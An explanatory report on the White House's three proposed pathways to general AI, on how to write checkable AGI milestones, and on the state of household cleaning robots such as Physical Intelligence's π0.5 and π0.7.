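# Three pathways to artificial general intelligence: broadening narrow systems, unifying methods, and solving specific challenges such as transfer learning

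## Where the three pathways come from and what each one claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. For most of the field's history, people have instead built narrow AI, meaning systems for one application area, such as chess, translation or image recognition. Researchers disagree about what would lead from narrow AI to AGI, and in 2016 a White House council sorted their views into three pathways. In the first, narrow systems gradually take on more and messier tasks until a single system covers most of what people can do. In the second, one method comes to do what previously took several. In the third, the field has to solve a specific technical problem. Researchers most often named transfer learning, which means using what a system learned on one task to learn or perform another with less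 data.

### How the list arose

The list comes from the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which surveys the technology and its policy questions. The council coordinates science policy across US federal agencies, and its subcommittee on machine learning and AI drafted the text over the summer of 2016. In the same months, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held five public workshops with universities and other partners. They covered law and governance (Seattle), AI for social good (Washington), emerging topics (Palo Alto), safety and control (Pittsburgh), and social and economic effects (New York). More than 2,000 people attended in person, and the office received 161 replies to its request for written comments.

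At the workshops and the meetings around them, officials asked researchers how a government could recognise milestones of progress, especially those indicating that general AI may be approaching. (A milestone is an observable achievement, described in advance, that marks progress along a pathway.) The researchers tended to give what the National Science and Technology Council described as "three distinct but related" types of answer. The Council did not name the researchers or count how many held each view, so its list summarises conversations and carries less weight than a survey would. Because the officials wanted to know how to recognise progress, each entry pairs a theory of how general AI would come about with an example of something they could look out for.

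How hard general AI is to achieve depends on how it is defined. The National Science and Technology Council's definition requires apparently intelligent behaviour at least as advanced as a person's across the full range of cognitive tasks. It doesn't address whether the system understands anything. A companion document published the same month by NITRD, the federal programme for networking and information technology research, set a lower standard. Its *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* requires only that general AI function well "across a variety of cognitive domains". A system that worked well in a dozen fields and failed in others could meet the second definition but not the first. The three pathways go with the stricter definition.

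### The machine learning behind the answers

Programmers built expert systems, an older approach to AI, by interviewing specialists and writing their rules into code. Most recent AI instead uses machine learning, in which practitioners start with data and look for a rule that fits it. The National Science and Technology Council gave the example of a company that wants to catch fraudulent logins. The company gathers past attempts, labels each one in hindsight as fraudulent or not, and derives a rule that predicts which future attempts are likely to be fraudulent.

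The steps are the same for most tasks. The practitioner chooses a model, a mathematical structure with adjustable numbers called parameters, often many millions of them. An objective function scores each setting of the parameters, typically rewarding a close match to the data and a simple rule. Training is the search for settings that score well. Nobody can try every setting, so a good training algorithm has to find very good ones with a feasible amount of computing.

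The practitioner also keeps some of the data back as a test set, because the aim is generalisation, which means being right about cases that were not in the training data. Even good models can fail at this in strange ways. The National Science and Technology Council mentioned image-labelling models that identify objects with high confidence in images that any person would see as random noise.

Generalisation in this sense is limited to one task. A fraud model that judges new logins correctly has generalised, but it has learned nothing useful about insurance claims. Transfer learning uses what a model has learned on one task to help with another.

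A neural network is a model made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit combines the numbers it receives and passes the result on. In image recognition, the first layer might detect simple patterns, the next layer might detect patterns made up of those, and so on. Deep learning means using many layers, and by 2016 some networks had more than a hundred.

Practitioners can first train a model on broad data (pretraining) and then adjust it on a smaller, specific dataset (fine-tuning). Reinforcement learning uses a reward signal instead of labelled examples. The system tries actions, the signal scores the results, and training makes higher-scoring actions more likely.

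### Broadening

The argument for broadening is based on the premise that narrow and general AI differ only in degree. If so, general AI requires no separate invention. Engineers would extend a working system to neighbouring tasks, then to less structured ones, until it covers too much to be called narrow. The National Science and Technology Council gave the example milestone of a robot that can do the full range of routine housecleaning tasks as well as a person.

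This argument relies heavily on the phrase "less structured." Chess has fixed rules, a board in full view and a definite winner. Cleaning a house has none of these, and two households may not even agree on what clean means. The Council did not explain the idea in its list, but its discussion of self-driving vehicles illustrates it. Nobody can describe the task of driving concisely. Obeying every traffic law is not enough, since a skilled driver will cross a double yellow line to avoid an accident. Roughly one person dies per 100 million vehicle miles on American roads, so a machine has to handle a great many rare situations correctly before it is as safe as human drivers. Breadth therefore includes the unusual cases within a task as well as the number of tasks.

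The robot is a slightly awkward milestone because the Council's definition of general AI covers cognitive tasks, and cleaning also takes physical skill. A system might therefore meet the definition without being able to clean a house. A robot could also clean houses as well as a person does and be useless at everything else, so reaching the milestone would show progress along the pathway but not that general AI had been achieved.

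### Unification

The second pathway is to unify AI's methods, which in 2016 were separate and each useful for a different type of application. The National Science and Technology Council repeated AI researcher Pedro Domingos's division of his colleagues into five "tribes": those who reason with abstract symbols, build networks inspired by the brain, borrow from Darwinian evolution, use probabilistic inference, or extrapolate from similar past cases. If this fragmentation is what keeps AI narrow, then the route to general AI is to merge the methods step by step. A milestone would be a single method that handles a wider range of applications that used to require several methods.

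That example is the vaguest of the three. The Council named neither a method nor a domain, so an official would have to choose both before looking for anything.

Broadening and unification are easy to confuse because broadening seeks one system that can do many tasks, and unification seeks one method that can. An engineer could use the same method to train a chess program and a translation program and end up with two narrow systems, which would be unification without broadening. A cleaning robot that used unrelated methods for vision, planning and speech would be an example of broadening without unification.

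The wish to put everything into one system is decades old. Allen Newell (1973), in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, complained that psychologists were producing excellent experiments that did not add up to a theory of the mind. One of his remedies was a single program that could follow the instructions for many different experimental tasks. In his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition* he wrote of "one mind that minds them all", and in *Précis of Unified theories of cognition* (1992) he offered his software system Soar as one candidate for a unified theory. *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995) argues that his approach did not overcome the difficulties of psychology's grand theories of the 1930s. Newell was trying to explain human thought, so his case supports unification in AI only by analogy. Engineers may still need several methods even if people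 have one mind.

### Transfer learning and other specific challenges

Researchers who gave the third answer thought that progress on particular technical "grand challenges" would open new ways forward, and that neither widening existing systems nor merging existing methods would be enough. According to the National Science and Technology Council, the challenge they cited most often was transfer learning. The Council's example is a model that learns to translate English to Spanish, then applies that knowledge to translating Chinese to French or writing poetry in Russian.

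Extending the model to Russian poetry is harder than extending it to Chinese-to-French translation, because poetry changes the task as well as the language and provides no source text to follow. In both cases, the claim is that earlier training should let the model learn the new task much more quickly, which is a weaker demand than doing it well at the first attempt. Testing this would require comparing the model with one trained from scratch.

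The wording "such as transfer learning" allows for other challenges, though the Council named none. NITRD described two shortcomings of the time that would be natural candidates. Image-recognition systems needed thousands of human-labeled examples, while most humans can learn from a few. Cluttered scenes with overlapping objects also easily confused machine vision, while children make sense of them effortlessly.

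The sources describe the role of transfer differently. The researchers at the workshops described it as a way of reaching general AI. *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides Michael Garris presented as co-chair of the subcommittee, lists the transfer of knowledge to other domains or tasks as a property that general AI has and narrow AI lacks, which makes transfer part of what general AI is. Either way, transferring knowledge well would not be enough to make a machine general AI, because the machine could still fall short of people over much of the range of cognitive tasks.

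### Why broadening had failed so far

The National Science and Technology Council listed broadening first, although earlier in the same document it wrote that attempts to reach general AI by expanding narrow solutions had "made little headway over many decades of research". The Council explains in footnote 12 that narrow AI is a set of discrete problems, which engineers solve with a toolkit of general methods plus some algorithms specific to each problem. Because each application seemed to need its own methods, it had not been feasible to generalise one narrow solution into a system that behaves intelligently everywhere.

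Strictly speaking, this is not a contradiction. In the earlier passage the Council gave its own reading of the history, while in the list it reported what researchers believed, introducing each answer with "in this view". But anyone using the list has to decide how heavily the history counts against broadening, and the footnote is more useful for that than the verdict. The footnote's objection holds as long as every application needs its own methods. Successful unification would remove that condition, and good transfer would weaken the objection because engineers would no longer have to start afresh for each task. Broadening could therefore fail for decades and then progress quickly after an advance on one of the other pathways, so it makes little sense to treat the three as separate bets with separate odds.

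NITRD agreed that virtually all progress had been in narrow AI, but it was a little more hopeful about what came next. It described a first wave of AI based on handcrafted rules and a second based on machine learning, and saw the beginnings of a possible third, in which systems would generalise across broader task domains and use past experience to solve new problems.

### The forecasts and what the Council left out

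The National Science and Technology Council agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. In the cover letter, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, wrote that machines were very unlikely to show broadly applicable intelligence at or above the human level within 20 years, a period now half over.

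Experts disagreed more than the word "consensus" suggests. A footnote gives a range of expert opinion from 2030 to centuries away, and in a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom that the National Science and Technology Council cited, half of the AI researchers thought human-level general AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040. The Council warned against optimism, citing Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, which was off by 30 years. It also cited a review of technology forecasts, which found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. That finding applies equally to a confident forecast of "not within 20 years."

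The same caution shaped the National Science and Technology Council's view of superintelligence, meaning machine intelligence beyond the human level. The Council held that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little impact on current policy. It argued that the right policies in the near to medium term are almost the same whether or not the fears are justified: address existing security, privacy and safety risks, and fund research on longer-term capabilities. This is reasonable if general AI lies well beyond the medium term. If it arrives sooner, the right policies could start to depend on whether the fears are justified while officials were still following the common set, and the Council's separate advice to monitor milestones would become important.

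The Council did not connect any of the three pathways to a date or a risk; its forecasts are for general AI by any route. It did not claim, for example, that broadening would take longer than a breakthrough in transfer learning, or that a unified method would be more dangerous than a very capable cleaning robot. Anyone who infers a timeline or the need for a particular safety measure from progress on one pathway is going beyond the Council's claims and needs separate evidence.

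## How to write a milestone that can be checked

The National Science and Technology Council advised officials to watch for milestones, but its own examples are too vague to check. Two careful people could watch the same robot clean the same house and disagree about whether it had done everything, or done it as well as a person would. To settle this, they would need to agree on what they mean by AGI, what a pass would prove, and exactly how to run the test.

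### Fixing the target

People define AGI in at least four ways, and each makes a different pathway look like the natural route.

The most familiar definitions of AGI are based on the range of tasks a system can do. When Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, he meant systems that could be used in essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a grid of performance and generality. Performance runs from no AI, through levels at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, to outperforming everyone. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level of performance.

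This kind of definition favours broadening, but the grid tracks broadening poorly because it has only two columns, narrow and general. A system could go from one field to a dozen and stay in the same column, yet most of the observable progress on the first pathway consists of such intermediate steps. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality on five levels and rate it separately from autonomy, efficacy and the complexity of a system's goals. According to Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that Morris and colleagues treat generality as binary. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) makes a smaller change, adding a middle column for systems that handle diverse tasks in several domains.

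A second kind of definition concerns learning. Ben Goertzel's book *Artificial General Intelligence* described AGI partly as the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was built. This definition favours transfer learning, and it can rank systems differently from a count of tasks. A system trained separately on a thousand tasks has the higher count, but one that knows only ten and can pick up an eleventh in an afternoon may be better at learning. Kriuk (2026), in the self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, argues that large models do extremely well on coverage but only partly adapt by themselves, since people still choose the prompts, the fine-tuning settings and the material a model retrieves. Relying on people for prompts may not be much of a shortcoming, since people need instructions too, but one can still distinguish coverage from adaptation. Morris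 and colleagues blur this distinction slightly by including the learning of new skills among the tasks that a general system must handle.

Other researchers define AGI by a list of abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this standard into ten abilities using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 percentage points, divided among narrower skills. General knowledge, for instance, has 2 points each for commonsense, science, social science, history and culture. A grader gives the model tasks for each skill and adds up the points, and a total of 100% means AGI.

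| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

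These were still the newest official scores in August 2026, when the website of Hendrycks and colleagues listed no model after GPT-5, so the totals are a poor guide to current systems.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the total is also an arithmetic mean, so strength in one ability can make up for the absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero. That seems too harsh for a model with full marks in mathematics, but it shows how much the total depends on the formula.

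Burnell and colleagues also use ten abilities, though their list differs and includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). They would place the system on the range of human scores for each ability, without combining the results into a total. A reader could then see, for example, that the system beats 80% of people at reasoning and 10% at learning.

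A list of scores can favour either the broadening pathway, if the reader looks at the rising total, or the third pathway of solving specific challenges, if the reader looks at the zeros. Hendrycks and colleagues name several such challenges, including continual learning, false recall and the abstract reasoning that the ARC-AGI puzzles test.

The fourth kind of definition refers to an underlying mechanism. Lassiter and Bent quote Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1976 proposal that a physical symbol system, roughly a machine that stores and manipulates symbols, has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". If they were right, an observer would look for the right mechanism, and unification would be the obvious route. But the observer has to accept the theory before the milestone means anything. Morris and colleagues make it a principle to define AGI by capabilities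 and leave mechanisms open, as do Burnell and colleagues.

Definitions also differ in the level of performance they require. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as the standard, while one definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires an AI to outdo the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. A forecast for one of these definitions can be badly wrong for the other. The Council's definition, which is one of those that count tasks, compares the machine with a person but doesn't specify which person, so every milestone has to specify one.

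### Deciding what a pass would show

A milestone is necessary for AGI if every AGI would pass it, so a system that fails it is not AGI. It is sufficient if nothing short of AGI could pass it. Most proposed milestones are neither, so passing one is evidence of AGI but not proof.

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field, wrote in 2005 that real human-level AI would imply that machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay, which is a necessary condition. Hendrycks and colleagues intend a score of 100% to be both necessary and sufficient. Burnell and colleagues are more careful about sufficiency. If a system reached the 99th percentile of their human sample on all ten abilities, they would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample captures everything people can do. The cleaning robot is neither necessary nor sufficient under the Council's definition.

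"Necessary" and "sufficient" describe the system under test. Officials usually want to know about future systems, and a system's failure today doesn't rule out its successor passing next year. For forecasting, nearly every milestone is therefore evidence, and forecasters have to judge how strong it is.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI within ten years. Before any robot attempts the housecleaning test, she asks how likely a pass by a certain date would be in each case. She decides that 80% of the worlds where AGI arrives within ten years would see a pass by then, and so would 40% of the worlds where it does not. Out of 100 possible worlds, 20 have AGI within ten years and 16 of those see a pass. Of the other 80, 32 see a pass. If a robot does pass, she is in one of those 48 worlds, and 16 of them have AGI within ten years:

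P(AGI within ten years | pass) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.48 ≈ 33%

If no robot has passed by the date, 52 worlds remain. AGI arrives within ten years in only 4 of them, so her estimate should fall to about 8%. In this example, a failure is more informative than a pass.

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, here 80 to 40. If a pass were equally likely in both kinds of world, it should not change her estimate, however impressive the robot looked. If the robot passed in only 4% of the worlds without AGI, a pass would raise her estimate from 20% to 83%. A good evidential milestone should therefore be hard to reach while AGI is still far off, which proposals often neglect.

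Nobody can count possible worlds, so the inputs are judgements, and the 33% is no more precise than they are. The official could also easily count the same evidence twice. A second milestone with the same 2-to-1 ratio would raise the official's estimate from 33% to 50%, but only if it were independent of the first in both kinds of world. If one new training method produced both passes, the second should raise the estimate very little.

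### Writing the test

The best model for a household milestone comes from a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee, where researchers tried to draw a road map to human-level AI. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) describe seven scenarios, including learning unfamiliar video games and working through a school reading curriculum. They insist on specifying both the task and the environment for each scenario. Unless the environment is specified, other researchers will find it hard to repeat a convincing demonstration or compare it with others.

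One of the seven came from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In the workshop's version, the robot has to knock on the front door, explain itself, find the kitchen and the supplies, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the developers and no special knowledge of robots. The robot may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. Adams and colleagues thought a ten-year-old could do this in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice.

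The Council's housecleaning milestone needs the same treatment. A version that an outsider could run might look like this:

| Part of the test | Rule |
|---|---|
| Homes | Fifty occupied homes of varied size and layout, some with children or pets. The judge draws them at random from volunteers after the developer has frozen the robot's software, and the developer never sees them beforehand. |
| Tasks | Tidy loose objects, wash the dishes, wipe the kitchen surfaces, clean the bathroom, vacuum and mop, change a bed, take out the rubbish, and do one further cleaning job that the householder picks on the day. |
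| Human baseline | Fifty adults who do not clean for a living each clean one of the homes on a different day. They are new to the home and have the same list, supplies and time limit as the robot. |
| Permitted help | The robot may ask the householder questions. Nobody may touch it, steer it remotely or change its software between homes. |
| Success rate | In at least 45 of the 50 homes, the robot finishes every task to the judge's standard without injury or damage. |
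| Judge | Inspectors with no tie to the developer, who arrive afterwards and do not know whether a person or the robot did the cleaning. |

The people should go first. If they finish the list in fewer than 45 homes, the standard is too harsh and needs fixing before the robot starts. Burnell and colleagues similarly want a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education to take cognitive tests under the same conditions as the AI, with the same instructions and tools.

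A claim of this sort needs a test in at least about 50 homes. If a robot succeeds in 45 of them, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97% (a 95% confidence interval). That range is narrow enough to distinguish it from a robot that succeeds two-thirds of the time, but not to show that it matches people who succeed 95% of the time. With nine successes in ten homes, the range would be 55% to nearly 100%, so a few good runs in a launch video are weak evidence.

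The rule on help should be strict because hidden labour is easy to overlook. Adams and colleagues deliberately allowed concealed staff to do the speech recognition and other perception in their virtual-school scenario, so that research on higher abilities did not have to wait. That is sensible in a research programme, but in a milestone the machine would get credit for the staff's work.

### Keeping out a bundle of programs

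A developer could pass a long list of tasks by writing a separate narrow program for each and adding a simple switch to choose between them. Adams and colleagues call this the "big switch statement" approach and admit that a task list is vulnerable to it.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, counts only a single unified system in its questions about when general AI will arrive, and it explains "unified" by example. The system must be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, say, or report its progress and identify objects while it plays a video game or assembles a model car. This requirement is meant to exclude a collection of specialised parts, not to add introspection as an extra skill. In the housecleaning test, the inspector could ask the robot why it had left one shelf alone and expect an answer that fits what it did.

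The clause rules out crude bundles of programs, but a language model placed on top of several separate programs could probably narrate what they were doing. Researchers also disagree about whether bundling matters. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose the components and because the human brain also has specialised parts. They concede that a model then seems to become more intelligent when someone adds better software around it. Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of such aids, because they think long context windows (the text a model can take in at once) hide the lack of lasting memory and search tools hide unreliable recall, creating a brittle illusion of generality.

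Broadening concerns what one system can do, so it seems reasonable to judge results and let the developer use whatever parts work. An unannounced task is then a better safeguard than an interview, because a bundle of programs has none for a job that nobody foresaw. The householder's extra request serves this purpose, and Adams and colleagues likewise wanted video games that the developers had never seen. A milestone for unification, however, must require developers to disclose how they built and trained the system, because no test of behaviour can show that one method replaced several.

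### How milestones fail

Chess shows that a narrow system can pass a milestone meant to indicate general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov, but its engineers could not have applied its skill to another problem without substantial reprogramming. Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, seemed broader, yet it fumbled a question about Chicago's airports that American frequent flyers could have answered. Adams and colleagues compare moving Watson into insurance or call-centre work to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task. Observers who took chess as a sign of general intelligence had underestimated how likely a machine was to win without it. Before adopting a milestone, it helps to ask an engineer for the easiest way to pass it.

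A second failure is leakage. If test questions or close copies get into the training data, a high score may reflect memorization. Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI companies sometimes train on material very similar to the tests, and they advise evaluators to reword questions or use similar but distinct ones. Burnell and colleagues want private test sets and outside auditors, and they note that many of the best existing benchmarks are fully public. Even a private dataset can cover only a small part of the task it is named after, so Hendrycks and colleagues define their abilities by descriptions of tasks and use datasets as partial checks. This gives graders more discretion, and they may disagree.

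Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* discusses the habit of changing the criteria after a success. Some of these changes are honest. People learned from Deep Blue that chess needs less general intelligence than they had thought, and it would have been silly to declare AGI just because they had promised to. But a sceptic who revises the test after every pass can never be proved wrong, nor can an enthusiast who relaxes it after every failure. The remedy is to publish the test and the two likelihoods before the result. The official who wrote down 80% and 40% is committed to 33% after a pass. If she later decides the test was poor, she can write a better one for next time, but she should say that she has changed her mind.

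When money depends on whether a milestone has been met, it matters who decides. Under an agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI updated in October 2025, Microsoft's rights depended partly on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and an independent expert panel was to verify any such claim. A panel removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it still needs a written standard. Without one, its members will argue over the definition themselves.

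### Choosing which milestones to watch

A well-written test can still measure something unimportant. In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone propose a way to choose milestones that give early warning of a particular event, such as AI reaching a high level of general ability. Experts list the advances they expect to come before the event, then together draw a causal graph with an arrow from each advance to whatever it would help make possible. An advance with many outgoing arrows is a good candidate for a canary, or early warning sign, because reaching it could bring progress in several places at once.

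A graph suits the Council's list well. The researchers who named transfer learning were in effect claiming that many other advances depend on it. In a graph, they would have to draw an arrow from transfer learning to each of those advances, so that others could dispute it. The graph would also show where the pathways depend on each other.

The graph's weakness is that its arrows represent beliefs. Adams and colleagues chose not to order their competencies, because different research groups pursued the same ones in very different orders and any fixed order would have favoured some approaches over others. A system might reach general ability without passing the canary, so a canary that has not been reached is weaker reassurance than it seems. The graph also gives no dates, and a canary with a vague name, such as "flexible memory", needs the same work on tasks, baselines and judges as the cleaning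 robot. A partial safeguard is to have groups from different research traditions draw their graphs separately, to watch the advances that most of them include, and to redraw the graphs whenever a system passes a milestone in a way nobody predicted.

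## Judging the broadening of narrow AI: robots that clean houses

No robot has shown that it can do the full range of routine housecleaning as well as a person, so the National Science and Technology Council's example milestone for broadening remains unmet. Robots have improved since 2016, and a single model can now control several kinds of robot and do many chores in homes where it was never trained, but it still fails often. The humanoid robot that households can now buy relies on remote human operators for anything unfamiliar.

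### Why a house is harder than a factory

A factory owner can put every part in the same place each time and design the building around the robot, but a home changes daily. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, treats these changes as the main obstacle for household robots, because nobody wants to retrain one after buying new pans or moving the furniture.

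The objects vary as much as the rooms. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), a post by a startup that trains AI models for robots, gives the example of a pile of dirty dishes. The robot has to pick up a spoon by the handle and a plate by the edge, even if it has never seen either one before. Instructions are also vague, and someone who asks for a clean bedroom expects the robot to know that worn clothes belong in the hamper, not on the bed. The same chore can also differ from day to day, since the dishwasher may be nearly full or the food on the plates may have dried.

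Robot vacuum cleaners avoid most of these problems because their one job is mostly moving around. A 10 cm error does no harm when a robot is crossing a room, but it would make the robot miss a glass it was reaching for. Cleaning and lawn-mowing robots are already a $10 billion market, and they have stayed narrow.

### How a model turns images into movements

Many of the best recent results come from vision-language-action models. To build one, a developer takes a vision-language model, which has learned from web data to describe pictures and answer questions about them, and trains it further on recordings of robots. A person usually steered the robot by remote control in these recordings, and training makes the model more likely to produce the movements that person chose.

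*π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues' technical paper on Physical Intelligence's 2025 model, describes a robot with two arms, a wheeled base and four cameras. The model is a transformer, the neural network design behind most large current models. Given an instruction such as "clean the bedroom," along with the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, it first generates a short subtask, such as "pick up the pillow." A smaller part of the network then refines random numbers, in ten steps, into 50 successive targets for the arms, grippers, torso and wheels over the next second. Simple controllers drive the motors towards those targets, the cameras supply new images, and the cycle repeats.

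In terms of probabilities, the model splits the problem in two:

P(subtask, movements | sensor data, instruction) = P(subtask | sensor data, instruction) × P(movements | sensor data, subtask)

The second factor does not include the owner's instruction, so if the model picks the wrong subtask, the robot may carry out the wrong action well.

### π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 and its successor itself, and chose the chores and the scoring. It compared versions of the model in mock kitchens and bedrooms, and tried π0.5 in three real homes that were not in the training data. In these homes, the robot had to put items in a drawer, clothes in a laundry basket and dishes in the sink, which took about two to five minutes each. Black and colleagues report consistent success in all three homes, but their score is roughly the share of steps completed, averaged over ten trials,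 so a robot that moved half the dishes earned about 50%. Partial credit is reasonable for research, but a householder would consider the chore unfinished.

The source of the ability matters more for the broadening pathway. Only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training showed mobile robots doing housework, and the rest came from other robots, the web and similar sources. Physical Intelligence measured what some of these sources contributed by training versions of the model without them. In the out-of-distribution test (one unlike the training data), the robot had to put named objects of unfamiliar kinds into a drawer.

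| Training data | Success, out-of-distribution | Success, in-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 94% | 83% |
| Without web data | 74% | 82% |
| Without laboratory data from other kinds of robot | 49% | 67% |
| Without data from stationary arms in many homes | 31% | 57% |

Each row removes one source from the full mixture, so the drops are not cumulative. Web data made almost no difference in familiar conditions but a large difference with unfamiliar objects. Black and colleagues suspect that it taught the model what such objects are. The full model scored higher on the out-of-distribution test than on the other, so the two tests were evidently not equally hard, and neither score is an estimate of how well the robot cleans a house. The table does support the conclusion that experience from other robots and from non-robot sources carried over to this robot.

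The researchers also varied the number of homes in the training data. With data from 104 locations, the model did about as well on four chores in the mock homes as a version that had trained in those same homes. For these chores, data from other homes seems to have made up for the lack of data from the mock homes.

The robot still failed at times. It had persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, its own arm could block its view of a spill it had to wipe, and it sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away.

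### π0.7 and chores outside the training data

A year later, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin et al., 2026) presented a successor that learned from much messier data. Its training recordings carried labels for speed, quality and mistakes, and some included a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. The labels let the model learn from clumsy and failed attempts without copying them, because an operator can later ask for top quality and no mistakes.

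Robot models had usually needed fine-tuning for each difficult chore. A single π0.7 model matched the company's fine-tuned specialists at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and on some of these tasks it achieved more successes per hour. Replacing several systems with one looks like broadening, although engineers had built the narrow systems for these chores first, and the π0.7 training data included recordings of them at work. The model did significantly worse when Ai and colleagues left out recordings of robots running on their own.

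π0.7 could also do some short tasks for which the company had collected no robot data, such as scooping rice into a cooker or wiping headphones. Longer ones needed help. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a robot with only the instruction to load a sweet potato into an air fryer made a few false starts and did part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company then used those coaching sessions to train the part of the system that writes subtasks, after which the robot did about as well without the coach.

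Success also depended on how people phrased the instructions. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, a researcher named Shi describes an early air-fryer experiment in which the success rate rose from 5% to 95% after half an hour of refining the explanation. A fair household test should therefore let the householder give the instructions.

It is also unclear how new the air fryer was to the model. After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two training episodes in which a robot closed one, along with related recordings in a public dataset. Ai and colleagues concede that with such varied data they can't definitively determine which tasks the model has seen. They argue that this kind of generalisation is essentially the recombining of familiar pieces anyway. That is fair, but it means that parts of an "unseen" task may have appeared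 in the training data.

The clearest case of transfer between robots is the laundry experiment. The company had collected most of its folding data on small, light arms and none on a pair of heavy industrial UR5e arms. π0.7 folded shirts with the heavy arms 80% of the time. It gripped the cloth from straight above, whereas people operating the small arms had often approached it at a tilt. Ten experienced operators, who had not folded shirts with the heavy arms either, succeeded 80.6% of the time by remote control, so the model adapted to an unfamiliar robot about as well as they did. A person folding a shirt by hand would be a much harder standard to match.

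Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90% on tasks in the training data, and rates of 60–80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot.

### Reliability over a whole house

A 90% success rate sounds nearly human, but a cleaning job is a long chain of steps. If a job has 20 independent steps and any failure spoils it, a robot that succeeds 95% of the time at each step finishes the whole job only 36% of the time:

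0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36  
0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

The rewritten housecleaning test requires success in 90% of homes. To meet that standard, a robot would need to succeed at about 99.5% of steps in a 20-step job and 99.9% in a 100-step one. The test has eight chores, so a robot that managed each chore 90% of the time would finish all eight in 43% of homes, and one that managed each 80% of the time would do so in 17%. Current robots would probably do worse than this, because cleaning a bathroom takes much longer than most of the tasks in π0.7's evaluation.

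Real steps are not independent. One awkward drawer handle may spoil five steps at once, and if failures cluster like this, the robot will finish more whole jobs than the formula predicts from the same average success rate per step. Recovery makes a bigger difference. If the robot detects every failure and can retry once with the same odds, its success rate per step rises from 95% to 99.75%, and it finishes the 20-step job 95% of the time. Detecting mistakes may therefore help more than a slightly better grip, although retrying doesn't help with failures that can't be undone, such as breaking a glass.

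### Outside assessments

Rivière and Denain provide only a partial check on the developer's claims, because they had to rely heavily on what companies had shown and reported. In February 2026, two months before π0.7, they graded tasks on a five-stage scale from "early research stage" to "production deployment." None of their six household tasks got past the third stage, "validated in lab."

| Chore | Grade | Reliability | Speed | New homes and objects |
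|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | About 5 times slower than a person on towels, at least 10 times on jeans | One model folded 50 new items in a new home |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Often fails at the first try | Slow, with videos sped up as much as tenfold | Some success with both |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot does the dishwasher, the storing of items and the surfaces | About 40% slower at the dishwasher | Some new homes, but no tests with varying amounts of dirt |
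| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Parts of the job only | About 10 times slower | Little evidence |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Spills water and wets leaves | Within twice human time | None shown |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Unclear, with only fragments attempted | Up to 2.5 times slower | No new recipes learned from a few examples |

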